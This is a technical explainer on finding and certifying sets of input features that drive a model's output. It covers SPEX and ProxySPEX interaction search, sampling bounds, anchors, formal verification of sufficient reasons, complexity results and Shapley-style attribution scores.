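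The proof of the O(Kt log n) bound assumes that the K groups are chosen uniformly at random from all groups with at most t members, and that every other coefficient is exactly zero. Under these assumptions, the chance of failure shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The assumption about random groups matters because, with 1,000 features and t = 5, 99.5% of the eligible groups have exactly five members, so a random choice would almost never include a single feature or a pair. In the film review, however, single words and pairs have some of the largest coefficients, and the groups overlap, which tends to make them touch the same pools and collide more often. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that real interactions may be correlated, and suggest that a more specialised algorithm could exploit the correlation.

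### Why noise is a problem for the Möbius form

A Möbius coefficient adds and subtracts many readouts, so their errors accumulate. With eight pools, the coefficient for all eight combines 256 readouts. If each readout has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the coefficient's error has standard deviation √256 × σ = 16σ.

A Fourier coefficient is an average of the same 256 readouts, so its error is σ/16. A two-passage chain has a coefficient of 1/4 instead of 1, but the signal-to-noise ratio is still 64 times higher than in the worst Möbius case.

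Kang and colleagues also prove a version of their bound that allows for noise, but they add an error of fixed size to each pool coefficient rather than to each query. The proof therefore does not account for errors accumulating. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that this accumulation makes the Sparse Möbius Transform fail in practice.

### SPEX and error-correcting codes

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) follows the same overall plan as the Sparse Möbius Transform but looks for Fourier coefficients. It draws eight random patterns, each containing about half of the features. Each of the 256 possible combinations of these patterns gives a mask, which keeps a feature if it belongs to an odd number of the patterns in the combination. Two coefficients collide when, for every pattern, the numbers of features their groups share with it are both even or both odd. Because the patterns are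 random, this is about equally likely for any two groups.

To identify the group behind an isolated coefficient, SPEX chooses a set of features and, in each of the 256 masks, removes those that were kept and keeps those that were removed. The coefficient stays the same size but changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the group's members. Repeating this with different sets gives a sequence of signs that depends on the group.

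SPEX takes these sets from a *BCH code*, a type of error-correcting code. Such a code adds check bits to a message, each recording the parity of certain message bits, so that the receiver can correct up to t errors. In SPEX, the "message" has one bit per feature, 1 for members of the group and 0 for the rest. The observed signs supply the check bits, but the message itself is missing, so SPEX fills it in with zeros. For a small group, this guess is wrong in only a few places. A pair makes it wrong in two, which the decoder corrects like any other errors. With t = 5, the decoder can also correct three misread signs for a pair, but none for a group of five.

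SPEX then subtracts each coefficient it has found and looks for newly isolated ones. It uses C = 3 separate draws of b = 8 patterns, and the number of queries is roughly

C × 2^b × t × log₂ n.

For 1,000 features this is 3 × 256 × 5 × about 10, or roughly 38,000 queries. The experiments used 43,008 because BCH codes come in fixed sizes. A code of 1,023 bits with 50 check bits has room for only 973 features, so SPEX uses the next size, which has 55 check bits. Those 55 check bits and the unreversed masks require 56 sets of 768 queries.

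The number of queries grows slowly with the length of the input. It is 27,648 for 64 passages and only 56% higher for almost 16 times as many features. All the queries can run at the same time. But prefix search is better for anyone who needs only one minimal sufficient set and can assume monotonicity, since it took 14 queries on the same 64 passages.

### How well SPEX predicts model outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP. ContextCite's evaluation also used HotpotQA. DROP's questions require steps such as counting or adding numbers from a passage. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP and the reviews. DistilBERT, a small classifier, rated the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions.

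The test for each input was to use the fitted coefficients to predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. The score is R², the share of the output's variation across masks that the predictions explain. The table compares SPEX with the better of LIME and Banzhaf values, two methods that give one score per feature.

| Dataset | Number of features | SPEX | One score per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
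| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions clearly matter in these tasks. But the perfect score on the shortest reviews means little, because the planned number of queries exceeds the number of possible masks for any input with up to 14 features. On long inputs, between a quarter and a half of the variation remains unexplained, possibly because the models have many small interactions or because SPEX missed some large ones.

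For medium-sized inputs, a regression with a term for every pair of features works about as well as SPEX. On HotpotQA questions with 32–63 sentences, its R² was 0.59, compared with 0.57 for SPEX. Kang and colleagues themselves suggest fitting every small group directly when there aren't too many features. A computer can handle the 43,745 groups of up to three that 64 passages form, but 1,000 words form over eight trillion groups of up to five, so a method like SPEX becomes necessary.

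HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than the other interaction methods did. In one example with 128 sentences, the group of three that SPEX rated most important consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

In another case, GPT-4o mini answered a harmless variant of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading *away* from five people. Pulling the lever achieves nothing and may strain a muscle, but the model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the word "trolley", which occurs twice. SPEX found a negative interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but a single prompt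 can't establish it.

Fourier coefficients are good for searching but harder to interpret. They can be converted afterwards with the formula

a(T) = (−2)^|T| × the sum of c(S) over all groups S that contain T.

For the two-passage chain, this gives a({12, 47}) = 4 × 1/4 = 1 and a({12}) = −2 × (−1/4 + 1/4) = 0, as in the first table. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, found that the conversion can matter. They ran SPEX on models of tabular data, added the strongest interactions to a simpler model, and ranked nine ways of choosing them by the simpler model's accuracy. On regression tasks, Möbius coefficients had an average rank of 3.71 and unconverted Fourier coefficients 4.61, where lower is better. But their datasets had fewer than ten features, so each input had at most 512 possible masks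 and SPEX used 500 queries. The comparison tests how to report interactions but not the search for them.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming a *hierarchy*, in which the smaller groups inside a group with a large Fourier coefficient usually have large coefficients too.

They tested this on 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. They ran SPEX on each sample until R² exceeded 0.9, took the groups with the largest coefficients, and removed one member at a time from each group. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

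Part of this pattern comes from the Fourier form itself. In the two-passage chain, each passage has a Fourier coefficient as large as the pair's, although only the pair has a nonzero Möbius coefficient. Any model that relies on chains or duplicates will therefore look hierarchical. A three-way parity will not look hierarchical, because its only nonzero Fourier coefficients are the constant and the one for all three passages.

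ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2.
2. Train *gradient boosted trees* to predict the readouts. These are a sequence of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest, of which about 200 are usually enough.
4. If it improves the predictions, estimate those coefficients again by regression on the same queries.

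The trees stand in for the language model because they run almost instantly and their structure makes step 3 easy. At a split on one feature, half the sum of the two branches gives the terms without that feature, and half the difference gives the terms with it.

Trees are good at finding hierarchical interactions because they split on one feature at a time. If the model passes only with both passages 12 and 47, keeping passage 12 raises the pass rate by 1/2. Among the masks that keep passage 12, keeping passage 47 raises the pass rate by 1, so the second split is easier to find than the first. With a parity, no first split improves the predictions, so nothing favors splitting on any of the three passages.

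On the film-review and image-captioning tasks, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. The saving in running time was smaller, about three times and five times respectively, because training the trees takes time as well. Across four datasets, its predictions were about 15–25% better than those of a LASSO with one weight per feature. With the same limited number of queries, SPEX itself often did worse than the LASSO. (The main text says that the question-answering tests used Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix names one with 3 billion.)

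Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂ n queries, which is 768 to 3,072 for 64 passages and about 20,000 to 80,000 for 1,000 words. The 80,000 is more than SPEX would use. They chose this scale by analogy with compressed sensing, and no theorem shows that it is necessary or sufficient. In one experiment, they used only about 0.4 times n·log₂ n queries to estimate how 50,000 training images affect an image classifier. The queries were 300,000 models that other researchers had already trained on random halves of the images. ProxySPEX still found pairs of near-duplicate images, and images that were more useful together than separately.

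They also applied ProxySPEX to 96 attention heads at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, measuring the model's accuracy on history questions with 5,000 random selections of heads. When they removed the heads that seemed least important, the model stayed more accurate if they had chosen the heads with ProxySPEX than with the LASSO. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in the later layers.

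ProxySPEX did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random groups of five features, with no smaller groups inside them. The proof for the Sparse Möbius Transform assumes almost exactly this kind of function, though in Möbius form. The theory therefore covers interactions that don't overlap systematically, but ProxySPEX, the most efficient method, relies on systematic overlap.

### Are interactions in real models sparse?

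The most direct evidence comes from inputs short enough to test every mask. Kang and colleagues tested every mask on inputs with about 20 features, using a breast-cancer classifier and two language models, one that rated reviews and one that answered multiple-choice questions. In each case, a few thousand of the roughly one million Möbius coefficients explained nearly all the variation, and small groups of features accounted for most of it. A few thousand is under 1% of the coefficients but far more than the number of features, so a search with a term for every important group would still need many queries. Interactions added little on the multiple-choice questions, probably because a single sentence usually contained the answer.

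With 1,000 features, there are too many masks to check them all. For the longest reviews, SPEX's fits used only 82 coefficients on average, but they explained just 71% of the variation. These fits show that a short list of terms can predict a good deal, but they don't rule out other large terms.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, use Möbius-style terms, which count when every member of a group is present, and "or" terms, which count when at least one is. Ten duplicate features then need one "or" term instead of 1,023 Möbius-style terms. In one of their examples, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" together add 0.41 to a model's score for the next word being "acceleration". They cite earlier work that found 50 to 150 interactions per input.

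But they also found many interactions among large numbers of words, whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. Fine-tuning the models on new examples removed many of these within about the first 1,000 steps, and further training then added new ones. The interactions that survived were mostly among a few words, and other models tended to share them. A model's sparsity may therefore depend on how long it has been trained. Interactions that cancel out in the full prompt can also stop cancelling when a mask removes some of their words, and a sparse search would have to treat the remaining effects as noise. Zhang and colleagues selected certain words from each prompt as features, so we can't infer from their counts how many interactions a whole document would have.

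### A good average does not certify a set

SPEX and ProxySPEX are not proven to find every important interaction in a real model. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work. A fit with a very high R² can still be wrong about the set of features an investigator cares about.

An earlier example was a model that answers "Porto" whenever passage 12 is kept, except under one combination of ten other passages. A fitted formula containing only passage 12 would have an R² of about 0.998 but would wrongly imply that {12} is a certificate.

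Random masks also differ in size from the sets under investigation. A mask that keeps each of 64 passages with probability 1/2 will keep between 20 and 44 of them 99.8% of the time. A candidate such as {12, 47} keeps two, and the full prompt keeps all 64, so we can learn almost nothing about the error on either from the average error over random masks.

van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials*, calculated how many noisy queries it takes to make a fitted function accurate on *every* mask. Let σ be the size of the noise and ε the largest acceptable error. If interactions involve at most d features, with d fixed, the number is on the order of

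(σ²/ε²) × n^(d+1).

If the function instead has at most s Fourier terms of any size, with s no larger than n, the bound on the number of queries is on the order of (σ²/ε²) × n·s². Choosing each query after seeing earlier results doesn't improve either bound. When σ equals ε, and ignoring constant factors, the earlier bound is about 262,000 queries for pairs among 64 passages and a billion for pairs among 1,000 words. For ten terms of any size among 1,000 words, the second bound is about 100,000 queries.

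A small average error requires far fewer queries. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili showed in earlier work that, for a fixed d, the number of random queries needs to grow only with log n. The bounds for accuracy on every mask are also worst cases, and they treat small groups and few terms as separate conditions, so a function that meets both may need fewer queries. But an investigator who wants to know whether {12, 47} is sufficient doesn't need accuracy on every mask, because they can keep those two passages, remove the other 62 and run the model.

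## Checking and certifying a candidate set

Suppose a search on the bridge question returns passages 12 and 47. We can first check this pair with two queries. The *keep-only* test keeps those two passages and removes the other 62, and the *remove-only* test does the reverse.

### Keeping only the set and removing only the set

| Keep only the set | Remove only the set | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
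| passes | fails | the set is enough, and the rest is not | {12, 47} when the model needs both |
| passes | passes | the set is enough, but so is the rest | {12} when either is enough |
| fails | fails | the set has something the full prompt needs, but not everything | {12} when the model needs both |
| fails | passes | the set is not enough, and the full prompt can do without it | {20}, which does nothing |

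The last result doesn't prove the set is irrelevant. If passages 5 and 9 repeat the two-step chain of passages 12 and 47, then {12} fails the first test and passes the second, even though passage 12 is responsible.

A set can also do well on both tests and still be wrong. The set {12, 20, 47} gets the same results as {12, 47} even though passage 20 is unnecessary, so the investigator should also drop each member in turn, which takes k more queries for a set of k features. Missing passages are harder to detect. In the earlier cancellation example, {12} passed alone and removing it changed the answer, but the answer to the full prompt also depended on the passage that withdrew the correction notice.

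*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives the stricter definitions that formal work uses. A *sufficient reason* is a set of features that preserves the prediction whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive reason* is a set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction while the others stay fixed. A set is therefore a sufficient reason exactly when the features outside it are not a contrastive reason.

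If removing a set of passages breaks the answer, that one query proves the set is a contrastive reason, because removal is a kind of change. But one successful keep-only test covers only one of the many possible changes to the other 62 passages. Likewise, if the answer survives the removal of passage 12, rewriting that passage to name a different engineer might still change the answer.

### From one query to 2^62

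If the function is monotone, adding passages never turns a pass into a fail, so one successful query that keeps only passages 12 and 47 is enough to show that all 2^62 masks keeping both passages pass.

The same argument applies to removal. If the prompt fails without passage 12, every smaller selection without passage 12 fails too. So when the model needs both passages 12 and 47, three queries determine the result for all 2^64 masks: {12, 47} alone passes, the prompt without 12 fails, and the prompt without 47 fails.

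Without monotonicity or some other assumption, certifying a set of k features out of n requires checking all 2^(n−k) masks, because the last one could be the only one that fails. At a thousand queries a second, checking 2^62 masks would take about 146 million years. Spot checks can't prove monotonicity, so an investigator who doubts it needs another kind of evidence.

### Anchors

The usual alternative is to accept a small failure rate and estimate it by sampling. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define an *anchor* in *Anchors* as a set for which the prediction stays the same with probability at least τ (they use 0.95) when the set is fixed and the rest of the input is drawn from a stated distribution. Because they estimate this probability from samples, they require it to reach τ only with confidence 1 − δ.

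In one example, a model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is {"not", "bad"}. The samples keep those two words and replace the others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. Another model answers questions about a photograph of a dog. It answers "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor is the single word "What". The model also answers "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

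The search for an anchor starts with an empty set and adds one feature at a time. At each step, it compares the possible additions by sampling, with most queries going to the current best addition and its closest competitor until one is clearly better. It stops when the lower confidence limit for the set reaches τ. If several sets qualify, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with the largest *coverage*, the share of sampled inputs to which the rule applies.

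### A bound from masks that all pass

An investigator who already has a candidate set needs only a simple calculation. Let p be the failure rate, the chance that the model fails on a random mask that keeps the set. The chance that m independent masks all pass is (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). If p is larger than ln(1/δ)/m, that chance is below δ. After m passes and no failures, the investigator can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

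p ≤ ln(1/δ)/m.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so 300 masks without a failure bound the failure rate at about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 masks. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes fewer extra masks, since 691 are enough for a 1% bound. If each mask is run once, the bound also covers failures caused by noise in the readout.

For {12, 47}, 1% of the possible masks is still 4.6 × 10^16. A single repeatable failure proves that the set is not an exact certificate. One failure in 300 masks also raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Adding a passage to the set in response creates a new candidate, which has to be tested on newly drawn masks.

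### Why the search's own queries don't count

In the earlier prefix search, all five queries that kept both passages 12 and 47 passed, but this isn't evidence for the candidate set, because they would have passed regardless of the model. Whenever a query fails, prefix search goes on to add a passage that the query left out. Every failed query is therefore missing at least one member of the final set, so any query that contains the whole set must have passed.

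Random masks are less misleading, but a search is still biased towards sets that happen to fit them. If the investigator must reuse the masks, one correction is to divide δ by the number of sets the search could have returned. For the 2,016 possible pairs, this raises the limit after 300 passes from 1% to 3.5%. Only masks that keep the chosen pair count towards the 300, and a quarter of random half-masks do. It is simpler to draw new masks that always keep the pair.

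### Which masks the bound covers

The failure rate depends on how the investigator draws the masks. In the earlier prompt, passage 30 disputes the birthplace and passage 31 withdraws the dispute. With passages 12 and 47 fixed, the model fails whenever a mask keeps passage 30 and removes passage 31. If masks keep half of the other passages, this happens 25% of the time and a few queries reveal it. If they keep 99%, it happens only 1% of the time, and 300 masks have about a 5% chance of missing it. Mixing masks of different sizes helps, but the bound then applies to that mixture.

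Blanc and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier algorithm for finding approximate certificates. The algorithm works for any function, monotone or not, but measures errors over uniformly random inputs, which they call a significant shortcoming. Realistic samples can also be hard to produce. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues keep some regions fixed and superimpose another picture over the rest, which they admit is quite unrealistic.

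### Testing many groups

If an investigator runs a separate significance test on each of 64 passages at the 5% level, about three will appear to matter even if none does. If the tests are independent, there is a 96% chance of at least one false finding.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false, to a chosen level q, such as 5%. It sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i × q/k, and accepts the first i findings.

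Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, adapt this procedure to groups arranged in a tree. They test a group only if the larger group containing it was significant, and apply the procedure separately to each set of siblings. Suppose the 64 passages as a whole are significant, and the four groups of 16 have p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.6. With q = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The first two groups qualify, so the investigator then tests only their subgroups.

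In one application, a model predicts asthma attacks from medical records, and the tree contains 8,740 groups and single features. To test a group of diagnoses, Lee and colleagues erase it from the records of patients held back from training and check whether the model's errors consistently grow. Often a group is significant but none of its members is, and the method then reports the group. For a single prompt, random masks could replace the patients, and the model would run on each mask once with the group and once without it.

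The method assumes that a group containing an important feature has a significant effect itself. This assumption is much like the pooling rule, and it fails when the effects of two members cancel out. The method also assumes that the p-values of sibling groups are independent, which may not hold if their tests share masks.

The zero-failure bound needs a similar correction when there are several candidates. For ten candidate sets, using δ = 0.005 for each keeps the overall confidence at 95% or more, but raises the upper limit on each set's failure rate to about 1.8% after 300 tests without a failure.

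### Proving that no allowed change matters

*Formal verification* replaces sampling with a proof. The investigator fixes the candidate features at their original values and lets every other feature vary within a stated range, usually up to ε above or below its original value. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the prediction is the same for every input in that range. It needs the network's weights, so it can't check a model available only through an API.

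This range contains infinitely many small changes, but the masks used so far usually fall outside it because blacking out a bright pixel is far too large a change. A proof for small changes therefore doesn't imply that the set passes a keep-only test.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the proof with a small network whose input is (0, 1, 1). To check whether features 2 and 3 are sufficient, the verifier fixes both at 1 and lets feature 1 take any value from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron adds the three inputs with weights 2, 2 and 1, so its value is between 3 and 5. The verifier calculates such a range for every neuron, layer by layer. The final score is between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so the network always chooses class 2.

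If the ranges overlap, the set may still be sufficient, because the calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. A complete verifier then splits the problem into cases. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The verifier picks one unit and assumes its input is negative in one case and positive in the other. Both cases are simpler than the original problem, and the verifier can split them again. At worst, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of units.

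The investigator can find a small certificate by removing features one at a time and checking each removal with the verifier instead of a model query. This works even if the model isn't monotone, because fixing another feature only reduces the set of allowed changes, so a certified set stays certified when more features are added to it.

Anchors don't have this property. In the cancellation example, suppose random masks keep half of the passages. Fixing passage 12 then preserves the answer 75% of the time. Also fixing passage 30, the notice, lowers this to 50%, and adding passage 47, which withdraws the notice, raises it to 100%. An algorithm that stops when no single removal is acceptable can therefore miss a smaller set that qualifies.

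### Abstraction and refinement

Each verifier call can be slow, so Bassan and colleagues first build a smaller *abstract* network by merging neurons that behave alike. They track the error that merging could introduce, so the abstract network produces a range of outputs that always includes the original network's output. If a set is sufficient for the abstract network, it is also sufficient for the original.

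A set can be sufficient even if the merged network fails to prove it. In a simplified version of the example above, feature 3 alone is sufficient, but merging three hidden neurons into one gives output ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap. Merging only two of them gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap and so prove that feature 3 is sufficient.

When the proof fails, the method looks for an input that changes the abstract network's prediction and tests that input on the original network. If the original network's prediction changes too, the feature under test has to stay in the set. Otherwise, the method *refines* the abstract network by splitting some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at each refinement, until it either determines whether the feature must stay or reaches the full network.

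The table gives average times per image over 100 images. The range is the largest allowed change to each pixel value.

| Images | Network | Range | Full network | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 784 pixels | 7 hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 objects, 1,024 pixels | 2 convolutional and 2 hidden dense layers | 0.001 | 31 min | 20 min |
| GTSRB traffic signs, 1,024 pixels | 2 convolutional and 1 hidden dense layer | 0.01 | 6.5 h | 2.8 h |

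These networks are tiny by current standards, and the certificates are large. The average certificate contained 204, 308 and 231 pixels with time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds, or between 23% and 30% of the image.

Bassan and colleagues also used the verifier to check sets that the anchors method had found in about a second each. Only 25% of the MNIST sets, 3% of the CIFAR-10 sets and 17% of the traffic-sign sets were sufficient for every change in the range. These results are consistent with the guarantee given by Ribeiro and colleagues, which allows an anchor to fail on 5% of samples from its own distribution. But a guarantee based on sampling is a poor substitute for a verified one when an attacker can choose the worst case.

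### When the verifier runs out of time

On larger networks, many verifier calls reach their time limit without an answer. The search then usually keeps the feature being tested, so the set is still a valid certificate but may not be minimal. For one MNIST digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, this produced a certificate covering much of the image.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) present FaVeX in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. The method reports three groups of features: those the verifier has proved safe to vary, those for which it has found a change that alters the prediction, and those it could not decide. In later tests it lets the undecided features vary too, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the prediction.

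On a breast-cancer classifier with nine features, the usual method returns features 6, 7 and 9, although the verifier timed out on both 7 and 9. The new method marks only feature 7 as unknown and finds prediction-changing inputs for 6, 8 and 9. The resulting set is larger, but a reader can see which features have evidence behind them. On the MNIST digit, the pixels with such evidence cover only a small part of the image and point to a recognisable change in the digit's shape.

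FaVeX saves time by testing some features in batches with a binary search and by reusing the case splits from earlier proofs. De Palma and colleagues report that it finds inputs that change the prediction in networks with hundreds of thousands of activations.

### What additivity adds

A *neural additive model* passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + the sum of fᵢ(xᵢ) over all features i.

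This makes it possible to find the worst case for each feature separately. Suppose the model predicts "yes" by a margin of 7, and the largest drops that features A, B, C and D can cause within the allowed range are 6, 4, 3 and 2. A set is sufficient if the drops of the features outside it add up to no more than 7. The three smallest drops add up to 9, so at most two features can be left out. Leaving out C and D gives a total of 5, so {A, B} is one of the smallest sufficient sets. Trimming in alphabetical order would leave out A first and then have to keep the other three, giving {B, C, D}, which is minimal because no other feature can be removed but is larger than {A, B}.

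Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) turn this into an algorithm in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. A verifier narrows the range for each feature's largest possible drop until the features can be ranked, and these calculations can run in parallel. A binary search over the ranking then finds the smallest certificate in O(log n) calls on the whole model. For a general network, finding the smallest certificate can take exponentially many calls.

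The table compares this with trimming one feature at a time, starting with the features to which the model is least sensitive.

| Dataset | Smallest set: size | Smallest set: time | Trimming: size | Trimming: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 | 36 s | 16.27 | 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.76 | 133 s | 3.82 | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.59 | 318 s | 9.45 | 250 s |

On the last dataset, of loan applications, the new method was slower but gave a much smaller certificate. The experiment also included a version that replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took under seven seconds, but only 31% of the sets for CREDIT and 25% of those for FICO HELOC were actually sufficient. Evenly spaced samples can miss a narrow dip in a small network's output.

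### How hard the general problem is

The computational complexity results in the table explain these running times. They come from *Unifying Formal Explanations* and the earlier work it reviews, and they apply even when the whole model can be inspected. An *NP-hard* problem has no known efficient algorithm, and a *Σ₂ᵖ-hard* problem is believed to be even harder.

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
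|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Find the smallest contrastive reason | efficient | NP-hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient reason | efficient | one NP-hard check per feature |
| Find a minimal set that is sufficient with a given probability | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The smallest contrastive reason is easier to find than the smallest sufficient reason because a single example that changes the prediction proves that a set qualifies. Proving that a set is a sufficient reason requires showing that no change to the other features alters the prediction. The last row is the anchors problem, which is hard even for decision trees because adding a feature to the set can lower the probability that the prediction stays the same.

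Bassan, Huang and Katz also prove that, for the probabilistic version of the problem on neural networks, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest possible size unless P = NP. This holds even when the distribution contains only one sample, a case that resembles masking with one fixed baseline. These are worst-case results, so particular models may be much easier to explain.

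The problem becomes easier if one set of features is used for a whole dataset. The set is then judged by how often, on average, fixing its features preserves the model's predictions. Fixing an extra feature never lowers this average, so trimming finds a minimal set in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. But such a set describes the model's general behaviour and can be wrong for the bridge question.

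Additive models are easier only under certain conditions. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that checking a set and finding the smallest one both take polynomial time if each feature has a short list of possible values, as in masking, where a feature is either kept or removed. If features can take any value in a continuous range, both tasks are at least as hard as proving that an NP search has no solution, because finding the lowest output of even one small network can be hard. The algorithm for neural additive models makes few verifier calls, but each call may be slow.

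### What to record in a certificate

A certificate is only meaningful together with the conditions under which it was tested. For the bridge question, an investigator might record the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and input | exact model version, question and instructions |
| Features | 64 whole passages; the question and instructions always stay |
| Baseline | deletion; the remaining passages keep their numbers |
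| Readout | pass if the answer names Porto; one run per query at temperature 0 |
| Set | {12, 47} |
| Direct tests | passes alone; the prompt fails without it; neither passage passes alone |
| Range of changes | keeping or deleting each of the other 62 passages, with probability 1/2; no rewording |
| Assumptions tested | monotonicity, on 95 nested pairs of masks, with no violation |
| Queries | 14 for the search, 4 for the direct tests, 190 for the nested pairs, 300 fresh masks |
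| Error rate | no failures; at most 1% of such masks, at 95% confidence |

Finding the set took only 14 of the 508 queries. An investigator who assumes monotonicity could skip the 300 fresh masks and claim that the set holds for every mask, but the certificate should then list monotonicity as an assumption that passed a spot check. For a formal proof, the range would be the allowed change to each feature, and the last row would give the verifier, its time limit and any features it left undecided.

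## Subset search compared with attribution scores

A certificate specifies a set of passages, but many people who study a model's output want a score for each passage. The common attribution scores can be computed from the same kind of masked runs that subset search uses. The scores differ in which masks they use and how they combine the readouts, and these choices determine which causal claims they can support.

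### Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values

The leave-one-out score of passage i, f(N) − f(N without i), is a numerical version of the but-for test. The corresponding score for adding the passage to an otherwise empty prompt is f({i}) − f(∅).

*LIME*, an earlier method by the inventors of anchors, runs the model on random masks, fits a sparse linear formula to the readouts, and uses the fitted weights as scores. It can count some masks more heavily, usually those closest to the full input. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe ContextCite as a version of LIME that counts every mask equally.

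The *Shapley value* comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company that wants to divide its profit among its employees and knows what profit each possible team would make. For feature i, the value is

φᵢ = the sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

The first bracket is the probability that, in a random order of all n features, exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the effect of adding feature i to the set S. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its average effect over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

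With 64 passages, each passage's Shapley value is a sum of 2^63 terms, so investigators estimate it. *Permutation sampling* draws random orders and averages each passage's effect over them. Each order takes 63 queries, and the full and empty prompts are queried only once, so 100 orders take 6,302 queries. If a passage's true value is 1/2 and the readout is pass/fail, the estimate then has a standard error of 0.05. *KernelSHAP* estimates the values by regression on random masks, as LIME does, but with specific mask weights.

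Permutation sampling can take far fewer queries when the pass/fail function is monotone. The first passage that prefix search keeps is the one that turns a fail into a pass, so a passage's Shapley value is the chance that prefix search keeps it first when run on a random order. Finding that first passage takes about six queries, so 100 orders take about 600.

### One half for a chain, one half for duplicates

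If only passages 12 and 47 matter, passage 12 joins either an empty prompt or one that contains passage 47, each with probability 1/2. Its Shapley value is

- ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½ when the model needs both passages
- ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½ when either one is enough.

Passage 47 gets the same value by symmetry. The other 62 passages don't affect these values, because passage 47 still comes before passage 12 in half of all orders.

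The other scores differ from the Shapley value in how often passage 47 is present when they measure the effect of passage 12. If passage 47 is present with probability q, the average effect of passage 12 is q when the model needs both passages and 1 − q when either one is enough.

| Score for passage 12 | Value of q | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding it to an empty prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 |
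| Regression on masks that keep half the passages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regression on masks that keep 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | average over all q from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An investigator can tell a chain from a pair of duplicates by comparing scores at two values of q, but averaging over q hides the difference. Averaging does help when ten passages work only together, because each gets a Shapley value of 1/10, compared with a weight of only 1/512 from regression on half-masks.

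The table also shows which causal claims each score supports. A leave-one-out score predicts the effect of removing one passage from this prompt. A regression weight gives the average effect of a passage under the masks used for fitting. A Shapley value gives a passage's share of the difference between the full and empty prompts. None of these scores shows that a set of passages is sufficient.

The main argument for Shapley values is that they follow from a few reasonable conditions. According to *AttributionLab* (2023), no other score satisfies all four of these:

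- *Dummy*: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- *Symmetry*: interchangeable features get equal scores.
- *Linearity*: adding two value functions together adds their scores.
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to f(N) − f(∅).

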